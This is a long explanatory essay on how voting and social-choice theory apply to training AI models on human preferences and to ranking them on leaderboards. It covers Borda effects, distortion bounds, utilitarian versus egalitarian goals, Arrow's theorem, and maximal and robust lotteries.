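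Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to a mixed population's preferences ranks the options by Borda score, as in the Borda voting rule, if every pair of options is equally likely to be compared. An option's Borda score is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options.

The proof is short. When the scores $r$ fit the votes as well as possible, moving any one score up or down brings no improvement, and this happens only when each option's predicted wins match its actual wins:

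$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } \sigma(r_a - r_b).$$

The right-hand side rises with $r_a$, so an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. The argument holds even if the voters differ. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation goes back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that each competitor had a single strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues later worked out what it means for models trained on the votes of people who disagree.

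With two options, the Borda score is just the vote share. With three, it can favor an option that nobody cares for much. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, three equally large groups value summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
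| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

At a sharpness of 1, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others and comes first, even though it has the lowest mean. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. But the medium summary is also the only one that gives every group something, so an evaluator who cares most about the worst-off group would choose it too. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability and marking down polarizing answers. Its critics complain that it favors bland answers, though whether that is a fault depends on the goal.

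Borda's dependence on which options people happen to see is harder to defend. Suppose half of users value answers A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest mean. If C makes up 2% of the answers drawn for comparison, the fit ranks B above A, but if C's share rises to 4%, it ranks A above B. This happens even with unlimited votes, because the extra comparisons with C change what the Borda score measures.

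Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They used the answers to estimate utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Borda ranked the third of the four options first, though it was no group's favorite, while mean utility ranked "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each option appeared overturned Borda's winner. They selected this question, and their estimates depend on a model of choice, so this example doesn't show how common such reversals are, though similar discrepancies appeared in other Pew surveys.

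Borda also rewards insincere votes. A user whose favorite model is just behind a rival can help the favorite by voting against the rival in every comparison, even when the user prefers the rival to the other model.

### When votes do recover the mean

Votes rank options by mean utility if people's departures from the mean follow certain patterns. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by mean utility if these departures are independent across options and have the same distribution for each. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume only symmetry, meaning that departures in one direction are as common as equally large departures in the other. Under that assumption, a majority prefers the option with the higher mean in every pair.

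Symmetry alone isn't enough for the standard fit, however. Aouad and colleagues showed why in a simplified setting where utility depends linearly on an answer's features. The fit gives each user a weight that depends on the variance of their choices, $p(1-p)$, so users with the strongest preferences count least. The variance is 0.25 for a user who is torn 50:50, but only about 0.01 for one who picks the same side 99% of the time.

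Their remedy, the sign estimator, chooses scores whose order agrees with as many votes as possible, regardless of the size of the gaps between them. They tested it on simulated users modeled on real people, without imposing symmetry. The standard fit disagreed with the true mean on 12% of comparisons, and the sign estimator on 8%.

That is a useful improvement, but symmetry is least plausible where pluralism matters most. In the example of x and y, the mean difference is 0.175 in y's favor, with three quarters of users 0.275 to one side of that mean and one quarter 0.825 to the other. The low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant would produce the same lopsided pattern, and a majority vote on each pair would still leave them outvoted.

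Another approach is to collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person, instead of one, can be enough to identify the different types of voter if utilities have a fairly simple structure. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

An evaluator can at least find out where hidden context matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. They used Anthropic's votes on helpfulness and harmlessness, which judges had cast under separate instructions. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores after training on each kind of vote separately, but 53% after training on the combined votes, even though the model was not told that there were two instructions.

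On prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, a standard scoring model trained on the combined votes scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Scoring each reply by the low end of its spread instead reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This penalizes answers that some judges would strongly object to, which is a different goal from recovering mean utility.

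### How much utility a voting rule can lose

If votes can't identify the option with the highest mean utility, the next best thing is a limit on how bad the chosen option can be. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) provides one. The distortion of a method is the highest ratio, over every possible public, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A method that always found the best option would have a distortion of 1. In the example of x and y at $\beta = 10$, the vote selects x, and the ratio for that public is 0.625/0.45, or about 1.39.

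They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone votes by a private Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness, and that there are unlimited voters who each judge one pair. When there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

An example at $\beta = 5$ shows where the loss comes from. One special answer competes with many ordinary ones. A fifth of users value the special answer at 1 and the others at 0. The rest value it at 0 and each ordinary answer at 0.1. The special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because its few supporters nearly always vote for it while its many opponents only weakly prefer the alternative. Comparisons between ordinary answers are also evenly split, so a rule can find the special answer only by luck. The special answer has a mean utility of 0.2,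 against 0.08 for each of the others. The ratio is 2.5, just below the unavoidable 2.53.

A maximal lottery, which is a probability mix of options that no other option or mix beats in expectation, achieves the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee. Borda does not. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most $D(\beta)^2$:

| Sharpness $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a worthless answer over a perfect one | Maximal lottery | Borda, at most |
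|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The two rules differ because of what they compare. If $U$ is mean utility, any two options satisfy

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left[\tfrac14\,U(a) - \ell\,U(b)\right], \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

The coefficient 1/4 is the slope of the voting curve at its steepest point, and $\ell$ is the curve's average slope from the middle to the end. Let $a$ be the maximal lottery and $b$ the option with the highest mean utility. Nothing beats the lottery on average, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging gives $U(b)/U(a) \le 1/(4\ell) = D(\beta)$.

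Borda compares how its winner and the best option each do against the whole field, not against each other, so the proof has to use the inequality twice and the factor enters the bound twice. Some of the gap between the rules does not come from the proof. With three or more options, Borda's distortion is always above the minimum, and for very sharp choices it is at least about $\beta$, or twice the minimum. Its exact value is somewhere between that and the upper bound.

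Gölz and colleagues applied this to Chatbot Arena, which then ranked models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model. They treated each vote as coming from a random user with a random task. With sharp choices, the top-ranked model could deliver roughly $\beta$ times less average utility than another model on the list. They also found that the ranking depends heavily on which models are paired, and that under certain pairing patterns the loss has no upper limit. This worried them because Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

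These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that a real leaderboard comes close to them. The results still show that a high Bradley–Terry score doesn't prove high average utility, though they don't identify a better model on Arena. Gölz and colleagues left open whether maximal lotteries or another rule would work better on real leaderboards. Maximal lotteries can also be awkward to use, because a buyer who wants one model may get a mix of several.

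Knowing which groups users belong to can help. Brodkey and colleagues proved that a system with this information can achieve the same $D(\beta)$ for every group at once, even if the groups overlap and each user judges only one pair. The number of users required grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer, and the system is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

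### The 2026 reply

Gölz and colleagues found worse results for training than for leaderboards. Developers usually limit how far a model can drift from a reference version of itself, and under this limit the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

Their example has three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Most users love *c*, like *a* slightly and see no value in *b*, while a tiny minority value only *b*. Nearly all the comparisons involve *c*, so the fitted scores for *a* and *b* depend mainly on how often each beats *c*. Because of the minority's firm support, *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does, and so gets the higher score even though *a* is far better on average. This matters because the reference model almost never produces *c*, so the choice is effectively between *a* and *b*, and training favors *b*.

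In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the distribution of answers people compare and the distribution of answers the reference model gives. They measure the mismatch by $B$, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequencies in the two distributions. If no answer is more than 100 times as common in one as in the other, $B$ is about 4.6. They prove that distortion grows roughly as $\beta B$ in a representative case. If the two distributions match, distortion is proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

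Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and they contradict each other much less than their titles suggest. The 2025 paper explicitly left the matched case open. Both papers use private Bradley–Terry voters, judge success by average utility, and accept that some loss proportional to $\beta$ is unavoidable. Their assumptions differ mainly in how far the comparison data may depart from the reference model. In the exponential example, c appears about $e^\beta$ times as often as a or b, or about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 10$. The reply also studies a version of training that clips extreme scores.

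A developer can influence which result applies. Comparing answers sampled from the model about to be trained keeps the mismatch small, while reusing votes on other models' answers, as anyone who trains on PRISM does, may make it large. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that standard training does not usually break down just because users disagree. That conclusion is reasonable if the data are reasonably matched, but it is less reassuring for leaderboards, which have no reference model to stay close to and only pick a winner. The result that Borda does worse than the minimum still applies to them.

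### Harsanyi's case for the mean

The reply's subtitle calls standard training "a decent utilitarian aligner", which is praise only if a high mean is the right goal. Aouad and colleagues justify that goal with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns gambles, meaning choices with uncertain results. The theorem assumes that each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, and that society ranks them by the expected value of some utility of its own. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If society must also treat everyone alike, and the utilities are on a common scale, the weights are equal and the sum ranks options as the mean does.

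To see how the theorem excludes other rules, suppose one answer gives Ana 1 and Ben 0, another gives Ana 0 and Ben 1, and a compromise gives both of them 0.5. Ana and Ben are each indifferent between the compromise and a coin flip between the two one-sided answers, so the theorem assumes that society is indifferent too. If society scores each answer by its worst-off person, the compromise scores 0.5 and each one-sided answer scores 0. The coin flip then has an expected score of 0, so society prefers the compromise, which contradicts the assumption. The mean avoids this because all three answers score 0.5. The example is realistic for chatbots, which normally choose their words partly at random.

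The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society may have good reason not to rank gambles by expected utility. Flipping a coin between Ana's answer and Ben's gives both people a fair chance, which choosing Ana's outright does not. But if society ranks gambles only by expected utility and thinks the two answers equally good, it must rate the coin flip no better than Ana's answer. A critic who values fair chances can therefore accept Harsanyi's proof but reject his assumption about society.

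Shirali and colleagues defend the mean on more practical grounds. Votes depend only on differences between a person's utilities, so adding 5 to all of Ben's utilities would not change any votes. Suppose x gives Ana 3 and Ben 1, while y gives Ana 2 and Ben 1.5. The worst-off person does better under y. If we add 5 to Ben's utilities, Ana becomes the worst-off under both answers and does better under x. The mean is higher under x in both cases. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of utilities always rank answers the same way after such shifts, which rules out both the worst-off rule and Nash welfare.

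This shows which conclusions comparisons can support, but it doesn't settle what society should want. An evaluator who cares about the worst-off can collect other evidence, such as Arena's "both are bad" votes.

### Separate persons and priority to the worst-off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A person may accept a painful hour at the dentist for a healthy year because the same person gets both the pain and the benefit. Adding up utilities treats society as if it were one person. If utilities run from 0 to 1, and a change gives 101 users a trivial gain of 0.01 each but takes one user from 1 to 0, the sum rises by 0.01. Maximizing the mean therefore favors the change, even though one user loses everything the scale can measure.

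A defender of the mean can answer with another of Harsanyi's arguments. Someone who did not know which of the 102 users they would be, and thought each equally likely, would maximize their expected utility by accepting the change. Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their place in society, but he denied that they should treat the choice as a lottery with known odds, and argued that they would protect the worst-off position first. The thought experiment doesn't settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about how people should choose without knowing who they will be.

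Giving priority to the worst-off is a more moderate position, associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit. Everyone's gains count, but a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Raising $\alpha$ in the welfare functions of Sorensen and colleagues has this effect.

The choice of goal can matter even when votes and mean utility agree. Suppose three quarters of users value answer p at 0.9 and answer q at 0.6, while the other quarter value p at 0.1 and q at 0.6:

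| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes at $\beta = 10$ | 72% | 28% |
| Mean utility | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Worst-off group | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Better polling would not resolve this case, because an evaluator who knew everyone's utilities perfectly would still have to decide whether a gain of 0.3 for three quarters of users justifies a loss of 0.5 for the rest. In the example of x and y, by contrast, y is better by mean utility, geometric mean utility and the utility of the worst-off group, and x wins only the vote at $\beta = 10$.

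The mean preference reflects how strongly people feel, so it protects a minority with a lot at stake better than a vote does. Critics who attack averages on behalf of minorities sometimes miss this. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the mean can also favor the people with the most extreme preferences, whatever those preferences are.

Halpern and colleagues note that a more egalitarian goal also requires more data, because one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent public from one that is evenly and strongly divided.

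### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Everything so far assumes that 0.6 means the same for everyone. In the example of x and y, if the smaller group's 1 were worth less than 0.3 on the larger group's scale, x would have the higher mean. Asking each person to rank the answers can't rule that out.

One remedy is to rescale everyone's numbers so that each person's favorite option gets 1 and their least favorite gets 0. With only two options, the larger group's 0.6 and 0.5 become 1 and 0. The mean is then 0.75 for x and 0.25 for y, which reverses the result. Rescaling gives everyone an equal say by assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake, but in the example the smaller group has more at stake. Gölz and colleagues avoid this assumption by letting people use only part of the range from 0 to 1, but a given number must still mean the same thing for different people.

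Using one sharpness $\beta$ for everyone also implicitly compares how strongly users care. A user with a sharpness of 10 who values x 0.1 above y votes for x 73% of the time, and so does a user with a sharpness of 5 who values x 0.2 above y. A model that assigns both the same $\beta$ estimates the same difference in value for each, even though the second user's is twice as large. In general, it overestimates how much consistent voters care relative to others. If older users vote more carefully than younger ones, the estimated mean will lean toward older users' preferences.

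Comparisons between people are still possible. Almost everyone would agree that a student who can't afford college without a grant has more at stake than one who finds the topic dull. But that judgment doesn't come from the votes, and an evaluator who relies on it should say so. For a model that answers medical or legal questions, the evaluator could ask what happened to people after they followed the advice, which is easier to compare between people than their ratings of it.

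### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

One way to avoid such comparisons is to use nothing but rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 how little that leaves. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, each of whom ranks the options, possibly with ties. A rule turns their rankings into one ranking for the group. No rule can satisfy all four of these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* also sets out:

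- **Unrestricted domain:** whatever rankings people submit, the rule produces a complete ranking that never runs in a circle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers a to b, the group ranks a above b.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of a and b depends only on how each person orders a and b.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.

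Majority rule can produce cyclic preferences even when every user's ranking is consistent. If a third of users rank three models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averaging utilities, though it is sometimes used as an argument against it. The mean requires utilities on a common scale, which Arrow's framework excludes. Given such utilities, the mean satisfies the counterparts of all four of Arrow's conditions. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that treating the theorem as a disturbing paradox discouraged many economists from working on social welfare, and that economics still lacks an accepted language for describing information about utility beyond what choices reveal.

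Evaluators avoid the theorem in several ways, usually without mentioning it. The simplest is to compare only two models, as xAI did with Grok 4.1 and its predecessor. The Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science's *Social Choice Theory* states the result for "more than two alternatives", and with two, majority rule meets every condition. The theorem applies again once a buyer wants to include a third model in the comparison.

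Leaderboards that fit a Bradley–Terry model give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose 60% of users rank three models in the order X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so its Borda score is 0.6. Y gets 40% against X but 100% against Z, so it comes first with a score of 0.7. Without Z, X would win. If Z is a slightly weaker version of Y from the same laboratory, the laboratory has put Y first just by releasing Z. This is probably the most troubling of the escapes for a laboratory's rivals and for readers who take the ranking at face value.

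Other evaluators restrict the domain of preferences by assuming that people disagree along a single dimension, such as how cautious a model should be. If each person likes a model less the further it is from their ideal level of caution, majority preferences can't form a cycle (leaving aside ties). This assumption may be plausible for a single trait, but it is much less plausible for general assistants that people use for many different tasks.

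An evaluator can also do without an overall ranking. A maximal lottery returns a probability distribution over models instead, or the evaluator can publish each group's results without combining them. Another option is to collect ratings instead of rankings, as Kirk and colleagues did for PRISM. Averaging the ratings avoids Arrow's theorem but again raises the problem of comparing utilities between people.

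Weak Pareto can fail by accident, though nobody would give it up on purpose. A leaderboard satisfies it if the leaderboard compares every pair of models equally often, because each model has its own score. A reward model, however, scores every possible answer with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for a simple kind of reward model, the best overall fit can rank one answer below another that every annotator liked less.

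## Ranking models when groups of users disagree

Suppose the users of a leaderboard disagree about six models, a to f. In one electorate, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. A second electorate consists of ten equally large groups with these rankings, best model first:

abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb

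The two electorates have identical pairwise results but little else in common. In both, 60% of users prefer whichever model in a pair comes earlier in the alphabet. Haghtalab and colleagues devised the example to criticize the Bradley–Terry model, which produces the same ranking, a to f, for both electorates.

Suppose everyone tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the second electorate, every user ends up with their favorite, which is a for 50% of users, b for 30% and c for 20%. In the first electorate, the top three are the models that 40% of users like least, and those users' favorite is at the bottom of the leaderboard.

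### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues judge a shortlist by local stability, a property from research on electing committees. A list of k models is locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer the same excluded model to every model on the list. The idea is that a group larger than 1/k of users has a fair claim to one of the k places. In a full ranking, the top k models must meet this condition for every k.

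The limit for a list of three is one third. In the first electorate, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, so the top three fail. In the second, nobody prefers an excluded model to all three, so the same list passes. The first electorate's top two also pass, since 40% is below the limit of one half. Moving f up to third place repairs the ranking. Moving d or e there instead would not repair it, because the same 40% prefer f to d and e.

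Pooled results alone give little reason to promote f, which loses every comparison by 60 to 40. In the second electorate, putting f in third place would be a mistake because it would push out c, the favorite of 20% of users, for a model that everyone ranks fourth. To tell the electorates apart, the evaluator needs several comparisons from the same person, since only the first electorate contains people who prefer f to all of a, b and c.

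### Building a stable list

Haghtalab and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm to work with pairwise comparisons from a sample of users. To choose k models, it goes through these steps:

1. Treat every user as unsatisfied. Plan to fill half of the k places in the first round, half of the remaining places in the second, and so on.
2. Find a lottery over possible lists for this round. If the evaluator draws a list from the lottery and an unsatisfied user at random, the chance that the user prefers any given model to the whole list should be at most about one divided by the list's length.
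3. Choose the list in the lottery that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user is satisfied if their favorite on the chosen list is at least as good as their favorite on a randomly drawn list at least a quarter of the time, roughly.
4. Add the chosen list to the final selection, set the satisfied users aside, and repeat with the rest.

The method works because the number of unsatisfied users falls faster than the number of places. Each round leaves at most about a quarter of its users unsatisfied, while the next round has half as many places. In a round with n places, at most 4/n of that round's users can be satisfied and yet prefer the same excluded model to the whole list. The first round has k/2 places, so such users make up at most 8/k of all users. The second round has at most about a quarter of the users and k/4 places, so it adds at most about 4/k, and the third adds at most about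 2/k. The total stays below 16/k, plus an allowance for sampling error.

This guarantee is weak for the lists people read, since for a top ten, 16/k is more than 100% and the theorem rules out nothing. To get a full ranking, the evaluator can build lists of one, two, four, eight and so on models and put them one after another, but this multiplies the bound by four. A simpler version adds one model at a time for the users who are still unsatisfied, but it has no comparable guarantee. The evidence that both versions work in practice comes from simulations, where they did much better than the theorem's bound.

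### A test on simulated Arena voters

Haghtalab and colleagues ran the algorithms on simulated voters, because the algorithms choose each new pair of models based on earlier answers and so could not be run on votes that Arena had already collected. Using a 2025 release of Arena votes, they fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking of the 20 highest-ranked models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each category became a bloc of simulated users, sized to match its share of the comparisons. Individual users' rankings varied at random around their bloc's ranking.

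When users stayed close to their bloc's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed local stability at the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it failed only at the top five, and with a lot of variation it passed at every cutoff because no large blocs were left. Both new methods passed at every cutoff and every level of variation.

The published rankings suggest a reason for the failures. An early preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the two largest categories, which supplied 30% of the users, but sixth overall. A 30% bloc is within the limit for a top three but above the limits for a top four (25%) and a top five (20%).

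If this is the reason, the failure was not very serious. The finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and was the larger category's second choice. The smaller category's second choice ranked second overall. Local stability treats a user who slightly prefers an excluded model the same as one who dislikes the whole list. The categories also group prompts rather than people, and the same person may ask for both computer code and a poem. The simulation shows that a single ranking can fail users with different tasks, but not that it fails people with different values.

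The method's main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. In one run, the version with the guarantee used 39,080 simulated users, who made a median of 24 comparisons each and as many as 95. The one-at-a-time version used 74,150 users with a median of five comparisons. The theory also assumes that each user has one fixed ranking, whatever the prompt.

In return, any bloc larger than 1/k that shares a favorite gains influence, even if nobody has labeled it as a group. Smaller blocs gain nothing, so a group with 5% of users has no claim to a place until the list has more than 20. Large blocs may also feel underrepresented, because local stability entitles 40% of users to one place in a top ten, not four. Haghtalab and colleagues considered a well-known condition that gives larger blocs more places, but they proved that an evaluator can't reliably check whether a list of k models meets it, even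 if users rank k models at a time.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery, the probability mix that does best on the distortion measure, needs only pooled results. Let $M_{ij}$ be model i's margin over model j, meaning i's share of their decisive comparisons minus j's. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p_i$ for which

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every model } j.$$

A model drawn from the lottery therefore wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any fixed opponent.

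Suppose A beats B with 55% of the vote, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 65%. The margins are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the preferences run in a circle. In a three-way cycle, the best mix breaks even against each model:

- Against A: $0.3\,p_C - 0.1\,p_B = 0$, so $p_B = 3p_C$.
- Against B: $0.1\,p_A - 0.2\,p_C = 0$, so $p_A = 2p_C$.

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, they are 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. The mix also breaks even against C, since $0.2 \times 1/2 = 0.3 \times 1/3$. A company could run the lottery by sending each request to a model drawn at random with these probabilities. A reader of a leaderboard could instead treat the models with a positive probability as an unranked top tier.

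If one model beats all the others, a maximal lottery always chooses it. In the electorate split 60/40, that model is a, so 40% of users get the model they like least every time. Maximal lotteries solve the problem of circular majorities, but they leave influence with the majority in each pair. An evaluator can compute one from a leaderboard's existing votes if every pair of models has been compared often enough.

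### Duplicate models

In an earlier example, a laboratory put its model Y ahead of X on a Bradley–Terry leaderboard by releasing Z, a slightly weaker version of Y. An exact copy can also change how rival models rank against each other. In the cycle above, if all pairs meet equally often, B and C share first place with Borda scores (average win rates) of 52.5%, and A has 45%. If B's developer then releases an exact copy of B, C loses to both, and its average drops to 48.3%. A beats both, and its average rises to 48.3%. B and its copy each score 51.7%, so C falls from joint first to joint last.

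The maximal lottery avoids this. It still gives A a probability of 1/3 and C a probability of 1/6, while B and its copy share the remaining half. In the example with X, Y and Z, the lottery chooses X whether or not Z is included.

Real rankings also depend on which models are included. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that removing an influential model can reorder many of the others. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three or deleting five was enough to change the top model. These votes were chosen for their influence, so the result does not estimate ordinary sampling error. Random changes barely affected the order, but the result is still a good reason to treat a narrow lead as a tie.

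### Robust lotteries

A maximal lottery can change abruptly when the mix of voters changes. In the electorate split 60/40, it puts all the probability on a, but if the smaller group grew to 51%, it would put all of it on f. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a version that guards against such shifts, the robust lottery, in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*.

The evaluator first computes a separate set of margins, $M^{(g)}$, for every group g. The evaluator then chooses how much of the total weight, $\rho$, might move between groups, and looks for the lottery with the best worst case:

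$$\max_p \; \min_w \; \min_j \; \sum_g w_g \sum_i p_i M^{(g)}_{ij}.$$

Here $w$ can be any set of group weights obtained by moving at most $\rho$ of the original weight. This is the ordinary maximal lottery at $\rho = 0$, and at $\rho = 1$ it protects whichever group does worst, regardless of size.

In the 60/40 electorate, the lottery always draws a as long as $\rho$ is at most 0.1, because the larger group keeps at least half the weight. At $\rho = 0.2$, the probabilities are 75% for a and 25% for f. At $\rho = 1$, they are 50% each, and each group's worst-case win rate is 25%, because half the time the lottery draws the group's favorite, which at worst ties, and half the time it draws a model that loses. If the lottery always drew a, the smaller group's worst-case win rate would be zero.

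The compromise models c and d get no weight. This is ideal if users can choose between a and f, because everyone can have their favorite. If the company instead draws a model at random for each request, everyone gets their least favorite half the time.

Adding duplicates of a model can't manipulate a robust lottery either. Khalaf and colleagues proved that if the added versions do no better than the original against any opponent in any group, they don't improve the worst case or take weight from other models. This is because moving their probability to the original never makes the lottery do worse.

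### Robust lotteries on real votes

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 Arena votes from April to July 2025, covering 23 models. The data contained no information about the voters, so they grouped the votes by the language of the prompt: English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery put everything on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At $\rho = 1$, Khalaf and colleagues obtained this mix:

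| Model | Maximal lottery | Robust lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 29.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 0% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 6.7% |

When the analysis was repeated on resampled votes, OpenAI's o3 also gained weight as $\rho$ rose, although it is missing from this mix. The need for several models is therefore better supported than the choice of these four.

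To check that the gain was real, Khalaf and colleagues computed lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the other 20%. As $\rho$ increased, the win rate of the worst-served language group rose, while the best-served groups had a "modest decrease". Spreading the probability over several models also reduced overfitting. The gap between the overall win rate on the votes used to compute the lottery and on the held-out votes shrank from about six points to about two at $\rho = 1$.

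They found the same pattern in HUMAINE, the study by Petrova and colleagues, when they grouped its judges by ethnicity. The worst-served group gained on held-out votes, and the best-served groups lost a little. The lottery again spread over more models as $\rho$ increased.

Khalaf and colleagues also measured how often the majorities of two groups prefer opposite models in a pair, drawing the groups at random in proportion to their votes on that pair. This reversal rate was between 42% and 47% for the five most disputed pairs on Arena.

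The published rates can't exceed 50%, because they equal $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of a pair's votes that comes from groups favoring the first model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, the English group favored Opus, and the Chinese, Polish and Russian groups favored Gemini, though the Chinese majority was based on only five votes. Those three smaller groups supplied 32 of the 86 votes, which gives a rate of 47%. The rate depends on how evenly the votes are divided between groups with opposite majorities, not on how large those majorities are.

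Chance could produce such results fairly easily. The 23 models form 253 pairs. If two models were equally good in every language, all three smaller groups would rank them in the opposite order from the English group about one time in eight, ignoring ties. The five highest reversal rates are therefore weak evidence that speakers of different languages want different models, and the gains on held-out votes are better evidence.

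The main practical objection to robust lotteries is noise, because they need enough votes on every pair of models within every group. HUMAINE's smallest ethnic group in this analysis cast 1,392 votes on 15 models, or about 13 per pair. At $\rho = 1$, that group has as much influence on the result as the largest one, which cast 14,266. Supporters of the rule will say that a small group should not lose just because it is small. But the rule also lets the group with the least reliable data block the majority's favorite. A smaller $\rho$ limits that power but also weakens the protection.

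The analyst also decides which groups count. On Arena, grouping by language protects people who write in Polish, but not older or religious users, whom the data don't identify. Unlike grouping by label, local stability can detect a bloc that nobody has labeled.

### Maximum equal approval

On a political question, an evaluator may care more about whether people on both sides find a model's answer acceptable than about which model wins. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed choosing the answer with "maximum equal approval", meaning that the same percentage of people on each side say the answer fairly includes their view, and that this percentage is as high as possible.

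The second condition can do harm if an evaluator applies it alone, because an answer can meet it by satisfying both sides equally badly. Suppose one answer satisfies 40% of each side, and another satisfies 60% of one side and 70% of the other. Only the first satisfies the sides equally, but both sides prefer the second.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked people to rate models' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The default answers of xAI's Grok averaged 0.60 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.61 among people on the liberal side. Claude's averaged 0.64 and 0.70. A rule that only minimized the gap between the two sides would choose Grok, although both sides rated Claude higher.

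Their formal definition prevents this in two steps. The evaluator first discards any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other, then picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap. When Claude's answers are among the options, the evaluator discards Grok's in the first step.

Choosing the answer with the smallest approval gap can still lower approval when there are only a few answers to choose from. Suppose one answer scores 0.60 and 0.50 with the two sides, and another scores 0.52 and 0.70. Neither is better for both sides, so both pass the first step, and the first answer is then chosen because its gap is smaller. But one side gives that answer only 0.50, whereas both sides give the second at least 0.52. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score would avoid this. Stray and colleagues expect the problem to disappear if the range of possible answers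 is wide enough, because small changes in wording should make it possible to reach a point where approval is equal and neither side can gain without the other losing. In their data, switching between these measures made little difference.

### The experiment on balanced answers

Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 disputed issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They based 200 prompts on Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered each prompt in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each view a short paragraph. Each participant gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

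| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it survived step one | Issues where it was the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
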